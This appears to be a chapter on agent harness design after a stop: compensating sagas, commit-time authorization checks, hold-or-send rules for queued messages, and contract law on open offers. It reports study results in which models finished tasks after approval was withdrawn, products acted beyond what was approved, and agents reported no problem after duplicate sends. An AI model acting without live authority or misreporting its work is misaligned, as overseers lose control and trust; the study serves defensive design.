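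### Repairing what can't be undone

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. This works badly for a process that takes days, because the database may have to lock its records the whole time. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a process into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each short transaction comes with a compensating operation that can undo its effects, according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which adapts the idea to AI agents. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the finished steps, normally in reverse order.

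Suppose the workshop agent had booked the room, paid the caterer a deposit and then emailed the guests before the principal cancelled the event. The saga would email the guests a cancellation, then ask for the deposit back, then give up the room. The reverse order is useful here because no guest ever expects a workshop that has lost its room.

Unlike a single transaction, a saga lets other people see the results of each step before the whole process has finished. A guest may buy a train ticket between the invitation and the cancellation. The caterer may return the deposit but have already turned away another customer for that day. A compensating operation can often restore a number in a database to its old value, but sending a cancellation does not remove the invitation the guest has already received.

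Pat Helland, a database engineer, argued that businesses already work this way. *Building on Quicksand*, his 2009 paper with David Campbell, describes computing as memories, guesses and apologies. A company's computers hold copies of facts that may be out of date, so accepting an order for the last item in stock is a guess. If another branch sold the same item a minute earlier, the company has to apologise. Software can handle the common apologies and pass the rest to a person. How often to apologise is partly a business decision. An airline that sells more tickets than seats has decided that occasional apologies cost less than empty seats.

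An invitation is a guess of this kind, since the agent sends it before it knows whether the workshop will happen. Helland's company is still there to apologise when a guess is wrong, but a stopped agent is not. So before the first invitation goes out, somebody has to decide who will apologise if the workshop doesn't happen.

### How the repair can fail

A compensating message uses the same channels as the message it corrects, so whatever stopped the agent may block the correction too. The two messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If a guest's mail server was down at 09:55, a cancellation sent from another account could arrive before the invitation, and the guest could conclude that the workshop is back on. The cancellation should therefore name the event and date and say that any invitation arriving later no longer applies.

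The repair also needs correct details. SagaLLM, a 2025 system that applies sagas to language-model agents, relies on the model to find the inputs for its compensating calls. *Robust Agent Compensation* points out that the model can make up these inputs. A model asked to cancel "the Thursday workshop" could write to the guests of a different workshop. The harness can avoid this by filling in a prepared cancellation with details from the original message's row in the outbox.

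If a crash left the record unclear on whether the earlier message was sent, the apology may be the first Chen hears of the workshop. In that case, "Sorry for the confusion about Thursday" would confuse Chen.

The repair can have side effects of its own. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case in which someone approves a database update that also leaves a notification nobody approved. Similarly, if the agent had put all five guests on a calendar event, deleting it might notify the three who never got their invitations. Before letting the work continue, the paper's software, EffectMatch, compares the lasting changes an action makes with what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change tested and let every correct run through. But it can do this only for changes within the boundary it controls, which excludes an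 email that has reached a guest's server.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course midway, classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that rollback is limited when several agents are at work, because one agent's repair may interfere with another's actions. For example, if the other company's travel agent has already bought the speaker's ticket, the workshop agent can't treat the speaker's booking as its own to reverse.

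### What agent software can undo

*GoEX* (Patil and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for a runtime (software that carries out a model's actions) for agents. It was designed to let users check an action after it has happened, which the paper calls "post-facto" validation, and roll back its effects if it was wrong. GoEX combines undo with damage confinement, which limits the harm an action can do. For an agent that sends email, confinement might be a cap on the number of recipients or a list of permitted addresses. Confinement matters more than undo here, because checking a sent email afterwards alerts the principal to a mistake but does not retract the email.

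Few systems can roll back anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments from one session to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 expose any way to roll back. That count combines three abilities: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think it almost certainly overstates how many can undo outside effects.

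The collection is an incomplete overview of the field, so the imbalance matters more than the exact proportion. It also includes no work that scores how well a tool's side effects are rolled back after the authority behind them has lapsed. A principal faces roughly this situation just after revoking a misbehaving agent's access.

Ding and colleagues write in their survey that payments and sent messages "often have no literal undo" because the agent doesn't own these effects. They propose that every action should carry a handle, a reference back to the records that justified it. Suppose the agent took the workshop date from a calendar entry that turned out to be wrong. With handles, the principal could start from that entry and list every message that repeated the date. This wouldn't unsend the messages, but it would show who needs a correction.

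Some of the work since GoEX improves how agents repair the effects of their actions. SagaLLM writes its compensating actions when it plans the workflow. STRATUS, another agent system that POLAR describes, keeps a stack of executed actions and has a separate undo agent that reverts them. Other designs add safeguards before the agent acts. The Five-Plane architecture sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group, giving the example "An email sent cannot be unsent". Cordon, a system that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, keeps outgoing messages in a staged outbox until the task has passed its checks.

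Designs that act before a message is sent look more promising, since a repair arrives after the recipient has read the original. There is also little evidence on repairs. The RAC paper reports that an existing benchmark that simulates tool failures could not be used to study side effects, because all its tasks only read information.

### The two invitations and the announcement

The two invitations already sent need taking back only if the principal has cancelled the workshop, and how to do so depends on the guests' mail systems. Suppose one guest works at the principal's company, which uses Exchange Online, and the other uses Gmail. Nobody can recall the Gmail guest's invitation, so that guest needs a cancellation email. A recall would delete the colleague's copy, by default without alerting her. She need never know about the invitation if she hadn't opened it, but if she had read it, she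 would still expect a workshop and would no longer have the email that told her whom to ask about it.

The principal usually can't tell which of these has happened. Jenkins and Newman warn that even when a recipient's system reports that it has displayed a message, there is no guarantee that the recipient noticed, read or understood it. Sending a cancellation is therefore the better choice for both guests. Recall makes more sense when the content is the problem, for example if the agent sent the guest list and everyone's fees to the wrong colleague.

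Suppose the announcement had gone out at 09:00 on Wednesday and the principal noticed at 09:40. If the workshop is off, deleting the post leaves everyone who saw it in those 40 minutes thinking the workshop is on, with no post to check. Editing the post to say the workshop is cancelled, or publishing a correction if the service doesn't allow edits, lets them find out when they check. If the workshop is still on and the only problem is that the post came out before three of the guests had been invited, deleting it wouldn't help much, and the best repair is probably to invite them straight away.

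Deleting the post would be right if it had included something private, such as the speaker's phone number. The principal should then do so immediately and tell the speaker, who may get calls from people who copied the number before 09:40.

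## Whether queued messages should be held or sent

The harness needs a policy for the three queued invitations before anyone opens the log at 10:05. Under a hold default, queued messages stay unsent after the agent stops unless someone approves them, while under a send default they go out unless someone objects.

The argument for holding has three premises:

- The stop may have withdrawn the permission under which the agent wrote the message.
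- The message may be out of date by the time it goes out.
- A wrong message is harder to repair than a late one.

These premises are true often enough that a cautious developer might make holding the default and never revisit it. But each premise is false in some ordinary cases, and holding some messages causes harm.

### Whether the stop withdrew permission

Agents often act on an approval they read some time earlier. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens if the approval disappears before the agent acts. In one example, an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes its only approval. The files haven't changed, so a check on the files still passes and the release goes out against the owner's policy.

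Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, in which the service that performs an action checks permission in the same indivisible step as the action itself. For Chen's invitation, the service would confirm that:

- the principal's approval is still live;
- the facts behind the approval, such as the date, haven't changed;
- any step the invitation had to wait for, such as booking the room, has finished;
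- the recipient and the text are the ones the principal approved;
- nobody has cancelled the run that is sending it.

A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose the principal approves a Thursday invitation, moves the workshop to Friday, approves a Friday invitation and then withdraws that second approval. A harness that checks each fact separately finds a live approval (for Thursday) and a current date (Friday), so it sends the Friday invitation even though no live approval covers it.

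Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all for faults since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw, for example, still ran a queued action after the policy allowing it had been tightened.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes on their own. Five models worked through 18 tasks under a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the job without authority.

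| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool it could consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable 5's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the runs. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool well, checking it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The agents could not have detected some of the unsignalled changes with the tools they had, so those runs are weak evidence about the models' diligence.

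After a stop, no model is there to read a notice, so the program that sends the queued messages has to make the check. When the services in the study made this check, no unauthorised action went through, but that follows from the design, since the services and the scoring applied the same rule. The more informative results are that the check added less than a thousandth of a second on average and that the services refused no writes in runs where nothing had changed.

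Other designs also check authority just before an action. *AID-Guard* (2026), a scheme for authorising actions agents take on someone's behalf, rechecks authority at three points, and passing an earlier check never exempts an action from a later one. *Lingering Authority* (2026), on the permissions of coding agents, explains that without a recheck immediately before the action, revoking permission stops only new decisions, and actions the system has already allowed still take effect.

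With a check of this kind, the harness doesn't have to guess whether the stop withdrew permission. A crash or a lost internet connection doesn't withdraw it, and a cap on spending for model calls has no bearing on whether the principal still wants Chen at the workshop. In these cases, the permission premise gives no reason to hold a queued message.

Even when someone withdraws permission, the message may have another source of authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider a worker program that acts for two owners. If one owner withdraws, shutting the worker down would also end its valid work for the other, but leaving it running could let the withdrawn owner's tasks continue under the second owner's name. Their protocol allows a task to continue only after an explicit switch to a permission that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one. If the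 principal's company has a standing rule that every refund gets a receipt, a receipt could go out under that rule even after the principal had cancelled the agent's task.

### Whether events have overtaken the message

The clearest evidence that queued messages become outdated comes from social media. At 6:20 a.m. on July 20, 2012, hours after a gunman killed 12 people at a midnight film screening in Aurora, Colorado, the account of *American Rifleman*, a journal of the National Rifle Association (NRA), posted "Good morning, shooters. Happy Friday! Weekend plans?" The post soon came down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado shooting* (2012).

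Some critics blamed a scheduled post, and they may have been right, but this is unconfirmed. The Daily Dot found that the message went out through HootSuite, a tool that can schedule posts, and that the account had used it to post similar greetings on weekday mornings for months. But an NRA spokesman told CNN that "a single individual, unaware of events in Colorado," had tweeted it.

In January 2013, days after the news that its burgers contained horse meat, the British supermarket Tesco tweeted to its 47,000 followers that it was off to "hit the hay". Tesco apologised and explained that it had scheduled the tweet before it knew of the situation (Faull, 2013, *Tesco apologises for ‘hit the hay tweet’*). In July 2026, holiday photos that Kim Kardashian had scheduled several days earlier appeared on Instagram around the time her family announced her grandmother's death, according to Attack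 of the Fanboy's *Kim Kardashian slammed for posting vacation photos hours after grandma MJ's Death*.

The case closest to a stopped agent happened in Toronto in June 2012. Part of the staging for a Radiohead concert collapsed, killing at least one person, and the promoter, Live Nation, announced on Twitter that it had cancelled the show. Half an hour later it posted a promotion encouraging people to tweet about the concert. *Automation is Risky Business*, on the marketing blog UnMarketing, reports that the promotion stayed up for about 45 minutes and assumes it was pre-scheduled, which would mean Live Nation cancelled the concert but left the promotion in its queue.

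No agent failed in any of these cases, and the scheduling tools presumably worked as designed. The cases are a biased sample, since scheduled posts that cause no offence rarely make the news. Still, they show a limit of commit-time checks, which cover only facts that somebody has listed in advance. Nobody would list "no mass shooting overnight" as a condition for a Friday greeting. Catching that kind of staleness takes a person, or at least a program that can read the news and assess what it means for the message.

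Holding would have been the right choice for all of these posts, because withholding a greeting or a holiday photo does almost no harm. But some messages, such as a refund receipt, stay accurate however long they wait. Holding can also make a message out of date. A reminder that a workshop starts in an hour is useless if it waits two hours for approval.

### Whether a late message is easier to repair than a wrong one

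Sending an invitation late usually does less harm than sending a wrong one, because a line of apology is enough for the delay, but the sender often can't recall a wrong invitation. When a message has a deadline, holding it can do more harm than sending it with a mistake. In the workshop example, the venue is keeping a room free until Friday at 17:00. An email confirming the booking secures the room if it is sent at 16:55, but may be useless at 17:05 because the venue may have given the room to someone else.

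Safety warnings are the most serious exception. Early on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send an alert through CodeRED, the county's phone and text warning system. The dispatcher replied, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor," according to radio recordings that CBS News reviewed. The first alert went out about 90 minutes after the request, and Good Morning America (2025) reported that officials took nearly six hours to heed the call. In effect, the county held flood warnings by default until a supervisor approved them. A false alarm would have woken people for nothing and perhaps made them slower to respond to the next one, but a missed warning does far more harm.

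Holding also does harm when the message would complete an action the agent has already taken. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support system that looks up an order, refunds the customer and sends a confirmation. If email fails after the refund has gone through, a conventional workflow correctly falls back to a text message. If text messages fail too, the workflow skips the confirmation and reports success, so the customer isn't told about the refund. Similarly, a travel scenario ends with flights and a hotel booked for a customer who doesn't know about the booking.

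The conventional workflow failed silently in three of the 19 scenarios, always when several tools were down at once. Bholani's design, which searches for another working route and raises an explicit alert when there is none, had no silent failures. The tests used mock tools and a mock language model, and Bholani chose the scenarios, so the result shows how the failure happens but not how often.

If the agent stops after issuing the refund but before sending the email, the customer is left in the same position, and holding the email by default keeps them there. They may complain, ask their bank to reverse the original payment, or buy a replacement later than they could have. Sending the confirmation risks very little, because the refund has happened whatever the reason for the stop.

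### Weighing the two harms

The premises can be combined into one comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the message is still wanted, *C* the harm of sending an unwanted message, *r* the share of that harm that the sender can repair, and *H* the harm of withholding a wanted message. Sending does harm only if the message is unwanted, and holding does harm only if it is wanted. The harness should therefore send if

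(1 − *p*) × *C* × (1 − *r*) < *p* × *H*

If *p* = 0.9, *C* = 1000 and *r* = 0, the expected harm of sending is 0.1 × 1000 = 100. If *H* = 50, the expected harm of holding is 45, so the harness should hold. If *H* = 200, the expected harm of holding is 180, so the harness should send. Harm can be measured in dollars or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both options.

Solving for *p* gives the break-even chance, above which sending is better:

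*p* = *C*(1 − *r*) / (*C*(1 − *r*) + *H*)

In the example, this is about 0.95 when *H* = 50 and 0.83 when *H* = 200. The choice also depends on how much of the harm the sender can repair. With *H* = 50, it switches from hold to send once the sender can repair more than 55%. An email that the principal can recall from a colleague's mailbox might exceed that threshold, but the same email to a customer might not.

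*H* usually grows with time. Holding an invitation for an hour does almost no harm three weeks before the workshop, but the same delay the day before may mean a guest can't attend. The harness should therefore repeat the comparison as the deadline approaches.

The rule applies only to messages that somebody still permits. The fence from Khan's tests exists to stop an agent from sending messages after a cancellation because it calculates that they are probably still wanted. Once permission is gone, the harness can use that calculation to decide how urgently to alert a person, but it can't treat a favourable result as permission to send.

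### What changes when a person can be asked

A third option is to ask the principal. Suppose that *H* = 200, that the interruption does 5 units of harm, and that waiting for the answer does another 20 if the message is wanted. If the principal always replies and is always right, asking is by far the best choice. Its expected harm is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, compared with 100 for sending at once and 180 for never sending.

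Now suppose the principal replies only half the time. The result depends on what the harness does when it hears nothing:

- If it then sends the message, the expected harm is 5 + 18 + 0.5 × 100 = 73, which is still better than sending at once.
- If it never sends the message, the expected harm is 5 + 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 180 = 104, which is slightly worse than sending at once without asking.

A developer therefore has to decide what happens to unanswered questions before deciding whether to ask them.

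### Why the estimate of *p* is weak

A developer could estimate *p* by counting how often people release held messages. If reviewers released 36 of the last 40 messages held after crashes, the estimate is 0.9, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.96. Both break-even points, 0.83 and 0.95, fall inside that interval. If *p* is really 0.8 and *H* = 200, the expected loss is 200 from sending and 160 from holding, so sending based on the 0.9 estimate would be the wrong choice.

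The figure for one kind of stop also won't apply to another, since people who press "cancel" presumably want far fewer of the leftover messages sent than people whose computer crashed. The agent's own assessment is a poor substitute, since agents in Li's tests that had sent something twice usually reported that nothing had gone wrong.

Sometimes a rough estimate is good enough. For a flood warning with *C* = 1000 and *H* = 100,000, the break-even chance is about 1%, so almost any credible report justifies sending. For a message that might contain a customer's medical records, with *C* = 100,000 and *H* = 50, the break-even chance is 99.95%, and no estimate a harness could make would justify sending. Asking a person is most valuable when the estimate could fall on either side of the break-even point.

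*C* and *H* can also fall on different people. A wrong message embarrasses the company, while a missing refund confirmation mostly hurts the customer. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set *H* too low and hold too many messages.

### Sorting messages by what they do

Few developers will estimate four numbers for every message, but they can set a default for each type of message based on which numbers tend to be large.

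Some messages, such as offers, orders and invitations, create a new commitment. If one is sent wrongly, the recipient may accept, and the principal then has to honour it or back out, so *C* is high. *H* is usually low because the recipient isn't expecting the message. The harness should hold these messages by default. The main exception is when an opportunity is about to close, such as a bid due at noon, in which case the harness should ask someone immediately.

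A message that carries out an existing commitment, such as a promised travel confirmation, is nearly the opposite case. Somebody is waiting for it, so *H* is high. The principal usually still owes what they owed before the stop, unless someone entitled to release them has done so, which makes *p* high too. The default should be to send the message, after checking that permission still stands and that the message hasn't already gone out.

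For messages that only inform, the default should depend on what they report. A receipt or booking reference should be sent by default, because it describes something that has already happened and the stop can't make it false. An announcement describes a plan that the stop may have changed, so it should wait until someone confirms the plan.

Many emails do more than one of these things. "Your Thursday slot is confirmed, and could you also speak on Friday?" keeps one promise and proposes another. The harness should give a mixed message the most cautious default that applies to any part of it, so the confirmation waits too. Ideally, the agent would write two separate emails.

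Each message also needs a label, preferably added when the agent writes it, so that the label is already in the outbox if the model is unavailable later. The agent might mislabel an offer as a friendly update. The harness can reduce this risk by treating a message as a new commitment if it has no label or contains a price or a request for agreement.

### How the cause of the stop changes the default

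| Why the agent stopped | New commitment | Carries out a commitment | Only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user cancelled | Hold, then delete unless the user wants it | Hold and ask the user at once | Send receipts under a standing rule, if there is one; hold the rest |
| Crash | Hold, check the plan, then send | Check that it hasn't gone, then send | Send if still true |
| Someone withdrew permission | Hold | Hold, and pass it to someone with permission before it is due | Hold, and pass it on |
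| The provider paused the model | Hold | Send as written if it falls due during the pause | Send receipts; hold plans |
| Suspected compromise | Hold as evidence | Hold; a person writes a new one from trusted records | Hold; a person writes a new one |

The user who cancels a task is the best person to ask about its pending messages, and is still there to answer. When the user presses "cancel", the program could list these messages, with the ones somebody is waiting for at the top. The user can then decide in a few seconds which to send, whereas a reviewer would need much longer to work this out later.

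A crash changes less than other kinds of stop because the principal still wants the same things. The main risks are sending duplicates and acting on a plan that changed during the outage.

When permission is withdrawn, holding the outbox is not enough, because some messages may have already left it. Zhu and Wang tested this case with simulated services. An action that had already been scheduled still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only retired the permission. It did not take effect in either of the two runs that also had a fence at the receiving service. Their protocol reports whether the withdrawn permission can still cause actions, or that the answer is unknown, and it never counts a timeout as success.

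A principal can also withdraw one permission and leave another. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, three models could no longer publish code to the live site. In 11 of 12 runs they published it instead to a test site, which they had separate approval to use and which their instructions named as the fallback. Similarly, an agent that has lost permission to email customers could put its unsent messages in the principal's own inbox, if its instructions allow that.

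During a provider-wide pause, the harness can still send finished messages, but waiting for the model to update them isn't safe. Messages held for Claude Fable 5's return in June 2026 would have been delayed 19 days.

The provider can't make the choice either, since it doesn't know what the messages are for. After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, three companies that schedule social media posts left it to their users to decide whether to pause them. Buffer publicly told its users how to pause their posts and SocialFlow emailed the same advice, while Hootsuite sent no general message but helped customers who asked, according to MarTech's *Epicurious Becomes Latest Brand To Suffer Social Backlash From Tragedy-Related Tweets* (2013). A model provider could do what Buffer did and tell its customers to look at their queues.

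After a suspected compromise, *p* means very little, because the attacker may have written any of the messages, including a routine-looking receipt with a changed bank account number. If the log doesn't show why the agent stopped, the harness should use the most cautious row that could apply.

### Why a hold needs a reviewer and an end date

If nobody reviews a held message, it never goes out. The message is in effect cancelled without anyone deciding to cancel it, and neither the principal nor the recipient finds out. Every hold therefore needs a named reviewer, a deadline for their decision, and an action the harness will take if they miss it.

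An approval step for urgent warnings needs a person on duty and a second person who can decide if the first doesn't answer. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Kerr County judge, who headed emergency management, and the county's emergency management coordinator told state legislators they were asleep in the early hours of July 4. They woke only after other local officials tried to reach them. The flood killed more than 100 people in the county. An earlier alert might not have saved them, and the supervisor whom the dispatcher had to consult may have been someone else.

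The hold should end early enough to leave time to act before the message loses its value. For an email that has to reach the venue by 17:00 on Friday, the reviewer's deadline might be noon that day. If the reviewer hasn't decided by then, the harness can send the message, delete it and record why, or pass it to the backup reviewer. The developer should decide in advance which of these to use for each type of message.

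What the harness sends also has to match what the reviewer approved. In 12 of the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the product did something the approval hadn't covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In some, the screen had left out some of the command's arguments. A reviewer therefore needs to see the recipients, the full text, any attachments and the reason for the stop.

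Approvals should expire too. Santos-Grueiro's design issues a single-use permission for one exact action, which lapses after a set time. That time should be short, because the permission can remain valid after a revocation until it lapses. If the reviewer releases Chen's invitation on Tuesday at 10:30 but the mail account is down until Thursday, the harness should ask the reviewer again on Thursday, because the approval was based on Tuesday's facts.

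A reviewer who has to approve 300 messages one at a time will probably stop reading them. Grouping the messages by the fact they depend on helps, since one answer to "Is the workshop still on?" determines whether all three invitations and the announcement should be sent.

### The three invitations and the announcement

The harness can hold the invitations by leaving them in its outbox. The announcement is scheduled with the publishing service, which will publish it if no one acts. The first step on Tuesday should therefore be to unschedule the announcement and save its text.

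Suppose the cause was a crash. The principal probably still wants the workshop, so let *p* = 0.9 for both the invitations and the announcement. The other numbers are also invented, but they show how one stop can lead to different choices:

| | *C* | *r* | *H* | Harm of sending | Harm of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each invitation | 200 | 0.7 | 50 | 6 | 45 |
| Announcement | 1000 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 18 |

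A wrong invitation is easier to correct than a wrong announcement, because the principal can write to the one guest it misled the same day, while nobody can list everyone misled by an announcement. Delaying the invitations is also riskier, because guests may make other plans for that day, whereas the public can learn of the workshop on Thursday without much harm.

The harness should ask the principal on Tuesday morning whether the workshop is going ahead, with a deadline of 08:30 on Wednesday. If the principal hasn't answered by then, it should check that the calendar entry and the room booking are unchanged, then send the invitations. The announcement should stay unscheduled until the principal replies, and should go out only after the invitations. In Santos-Grueiro's terms, the invitations are a dependency of the announcement, and a service that checked dependencies at publication would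 block the post while Chen's invitation was still in the outbox.

If the principal stopped the agent because the workshop is off, the harness deletes the three invitations and the saved announcement without any calculation. If the principal cancelled the task only because the agent was doing it badly, the workshop is still on and the guests still need invitations, but the principal may want to rewrite them first. A "cancel" button could let the principal choose between these two reasons, so the reviewer would not have to guess.

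## Open offers and half-finished negotiations

The principal can delete a queued invitation, but the $4,200 offer has already reached the caterer's inbox, where the harness can't delete it. The offer generally stays open when the agent stops. In most legal systems, the caterer can still accept it and form a contract until a withdrawal reaches them, the offer expires, or some other rule ends it.

### How an offer begins and ends

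American contract law comes mostly from court decisions. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, summarizes them in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. Its definition of an offer, quoted in LibreTexts' *The Offer*, is a show of willingness to make a bargain that justifies the other person in thinking their agreement will conclude it. An email saying "Please cater our workshop for $4,200" is an offer, while "What would you charge?" is only an inquiry. The test is what the caterer could reasonably understand, so it doesn't matter that the principal never saw the email.

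If the caterer agrees to the terms while the offer is open, there is a contract. Open Casebook's *Formation* reproduces the Restatement's list of events that end the power to accept:

- The recipient rejects the offer or replies with a counteroffer.
- The time for accepting runs out, so that the offer lapses.
- The offeror revokes the offer, which means withdrawing it.
- The offeror or the recipient dies or loses the legal capacity to make contracts.

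An offer can also carry its own condition, such as "if our board approves the budget", and it ends if the condition fails.

A crash or a cancelled run isn't on the list of events that end an offer. The closest event is the offeror's death, but the offeror here is the principal, who is alive. Trans-Lex's *Lapse of an offer* (2019), part of a collection of principles of international business law, adds the case of a company that ceases to exist, which doesn't fit a halted program either.

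An offer without a deadline lapses after a reasonable time, even if the offeror doesn't announce it, according to Chest of Books' *Lapse Of Offer By Expiration Of Time*, an extract from an old American treatise. What counts as reasonable depends on the deal, so the principal may find out only from a court whether an offer has lapsed. When the parties are speaking directly, the recipient must usually accept at once. If a court treated a live chat like a phone call, any offer made in the chat would probably end if the agent stopped and the chat was cut off. That may be the only case in which stopping the agent is enough to end an offer.

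Revoking an offer works only once the recipient hears of it. In the 1880 English case *Byrne v. Van Tienhoven*, sellers posted a letter on October 8 withdrawing their offer. The buyers accepted by telegram on October 11, before the letter arrived on October 20. Chest of Books' *As To Mode Of Formation* recounts the ruling that posting a withdrawal doesn't communicate it, so the acceptance stood. A principal who decides at 10:05 on Tuesday to cancel the workshop, and tells nobody, is in the sellers' position. A few statutes differ. Chest of Books' *Revocation Is Not Effectual Until Communicated* describes a California code under which a revocation counts as soon as it is on its way.

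The news can also arrive indirectly. In an example from RVCC's *The Agreement*, a college textbook, Neil gives Arlene ten days to decide whether to buy his car. If she learns from a friend that he has sold it to someone else, she can no longer accept. Samuel Williston, who wrote a standard treatise on contracts, doubted that this rule was workable, because it is hard to say when secondhand news is clear enough (Chest of Books' *Indirect Communication Of Revocation*). A caterer who hears a rumour that the principal's AI is down learns only that nobody is answering email. Hearing from the speaker that the workshop is off is much closer to Arlene hearing that the car has been sold.

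Hiring a second caterer doesn't revoke an offer to the first unless the first hears about it. A restarted agent that has lost its record of open offers could therefore end up paying both caterers.

### Offers that the principal can't withdraw

Neil can also phone Arlene after two days and withdraw the offer, although he gave her ten. Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, generally allow this. Williston's *Revocation* traces the rule to the principle that an unsealed promise isn't binding unless the other side gives something in return, so an offer can be revoked even if it expressly promises to stay open.

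American law has several exceptions. If Arlene pays for her ten days, she has bought an option, and Neil must keep the offer open for that time. A recipient who relies on the offer may get similar protection. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (California, 1958), a building contractor used a paving firm's bid of $7,131.60 to calculate his own and won the job. The paving firm then said its bid was a mistake, and the contractor had to pay another firm $10,948.60. The court made the first firm cover the difference. If a bidding agent prices a job too low and then crashes overnight, its principal could be liable in the same way.

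Another exception applies to merchants buying or selling goods. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have enacted with variations, a merchant who promises in a signed record to hold an offer open can't revoke it for the stated time, up to three months (New York State Senate's *Firm Offers* (2026)). Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205* (2025) gives June 3, 2026 as the date New York's current wording, which refers to a "record", took effect. Suppose an agent ordering 200 chairs for a furniture dealer adds a friendly "we'll keep this offer open until the end of the month". If the agent's sign-off counts as a signature, the dealer can't withdraw the offer before then, even if the agent has stopped. A harness could check messages for such phrases before sending them.

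Civil-law systems, which rest on comprehensive codes, often start from the opposite rule, and the UN convention on international sales of goods, or CISG (United Nations (1980)), lies between the two. The table covers offers that the recipient has received by email but hasn't answered.

| Law | Can the offeror still withdraw? |
|---|---|
| US common law | Yes, unless the recipient bought an option or relied on the offer |
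| UCC section 2-205 | No, if a merchant promised in a signed record to hold it open |
| CISG, Article 16 | Yes, unless the offer indicates that it is irrevocable or the recipient reasonably relied on that |
| German Civil Code, section 145 | No, unless the offer reserved the right |
| French Civil Code, Article 1116 | Not before the stated or a reasonable period ends; the withdrawal prevents a contract, but the offeror may owe compensation |

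A commentary at Jurabibliotek describes Article 16 as a compromise that takes the common law position as its starting point. But under the article's wording, an offer can indicate that it is irrevocable "by stating a fixed time for acceptance or otherwise". Where an English lawyer reads a deadline as "you have until Friday at the latest", a German lawyer might therefore read it as a promise not to withdraw the offer before Friday.

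Under Article 15, the offeror can withdraw even an irrevocable offer if the withdrawal reaches the recipient before the offer does, or at the same time. If the recipient's mail server is down, a phone call can arrive before the email. Once the offer has arrived, an Outlook recall is a poor substitute for writing to the recipient, because silently deleting the email doesn't tell them anything, and someone who has read the offer can presumably still accept it. The principal should write to them as well.

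### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is the main American statute on electronic contracts. Under section 14 of the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*), two "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person's review, can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs had done. A program and a person can also form one. According to the act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

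The law firm Proskauer's post *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* lists the same act among the statutes relevant to deals made by AI agents, and notes that every state except New York has adopted it. The federal E-SIGN Act, which covers New York, also bars anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

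Section 15 of the 1999 act sets out when a message counts as sent or received, unless the parties agree otherwise. An email counts as sent once it is properly addressed, in a form the recipient's system can process, and in a system outside the sender's control. It counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". So after the agent stops, the caterer's acceptance counts even though nobody is reading the agent's mailbox, and a revocation that reaches the caterer's inbox probably counts even if the caterer hasn't read it.

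If the principal deleted the mailbox at 10:02, the caterer's reply may bounce, and nobody will have received it. But under the common law, an acceptance sent by post takes effect when the sender mails it. Whether email follows this "mailbox rule" is unsettled, and the act leaves the question to other law. Closing the mailbox is therefore a risky way to avoid an acceptance, and it also keeps the principal from seeing any that take effect.

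Under the act, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the result, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error and they report it promptly. The principal has no matching right when the agent makes the error. If the agent typed $42,000 instead of $4,200, for example, the general law of mistake applies.

Outside the United States, the newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN General Assembly recommended to governments in December 2024. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission that drafted it, published it with a guide for legislators. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a Commonwealth model law is meant to make enactment easier for member countries.

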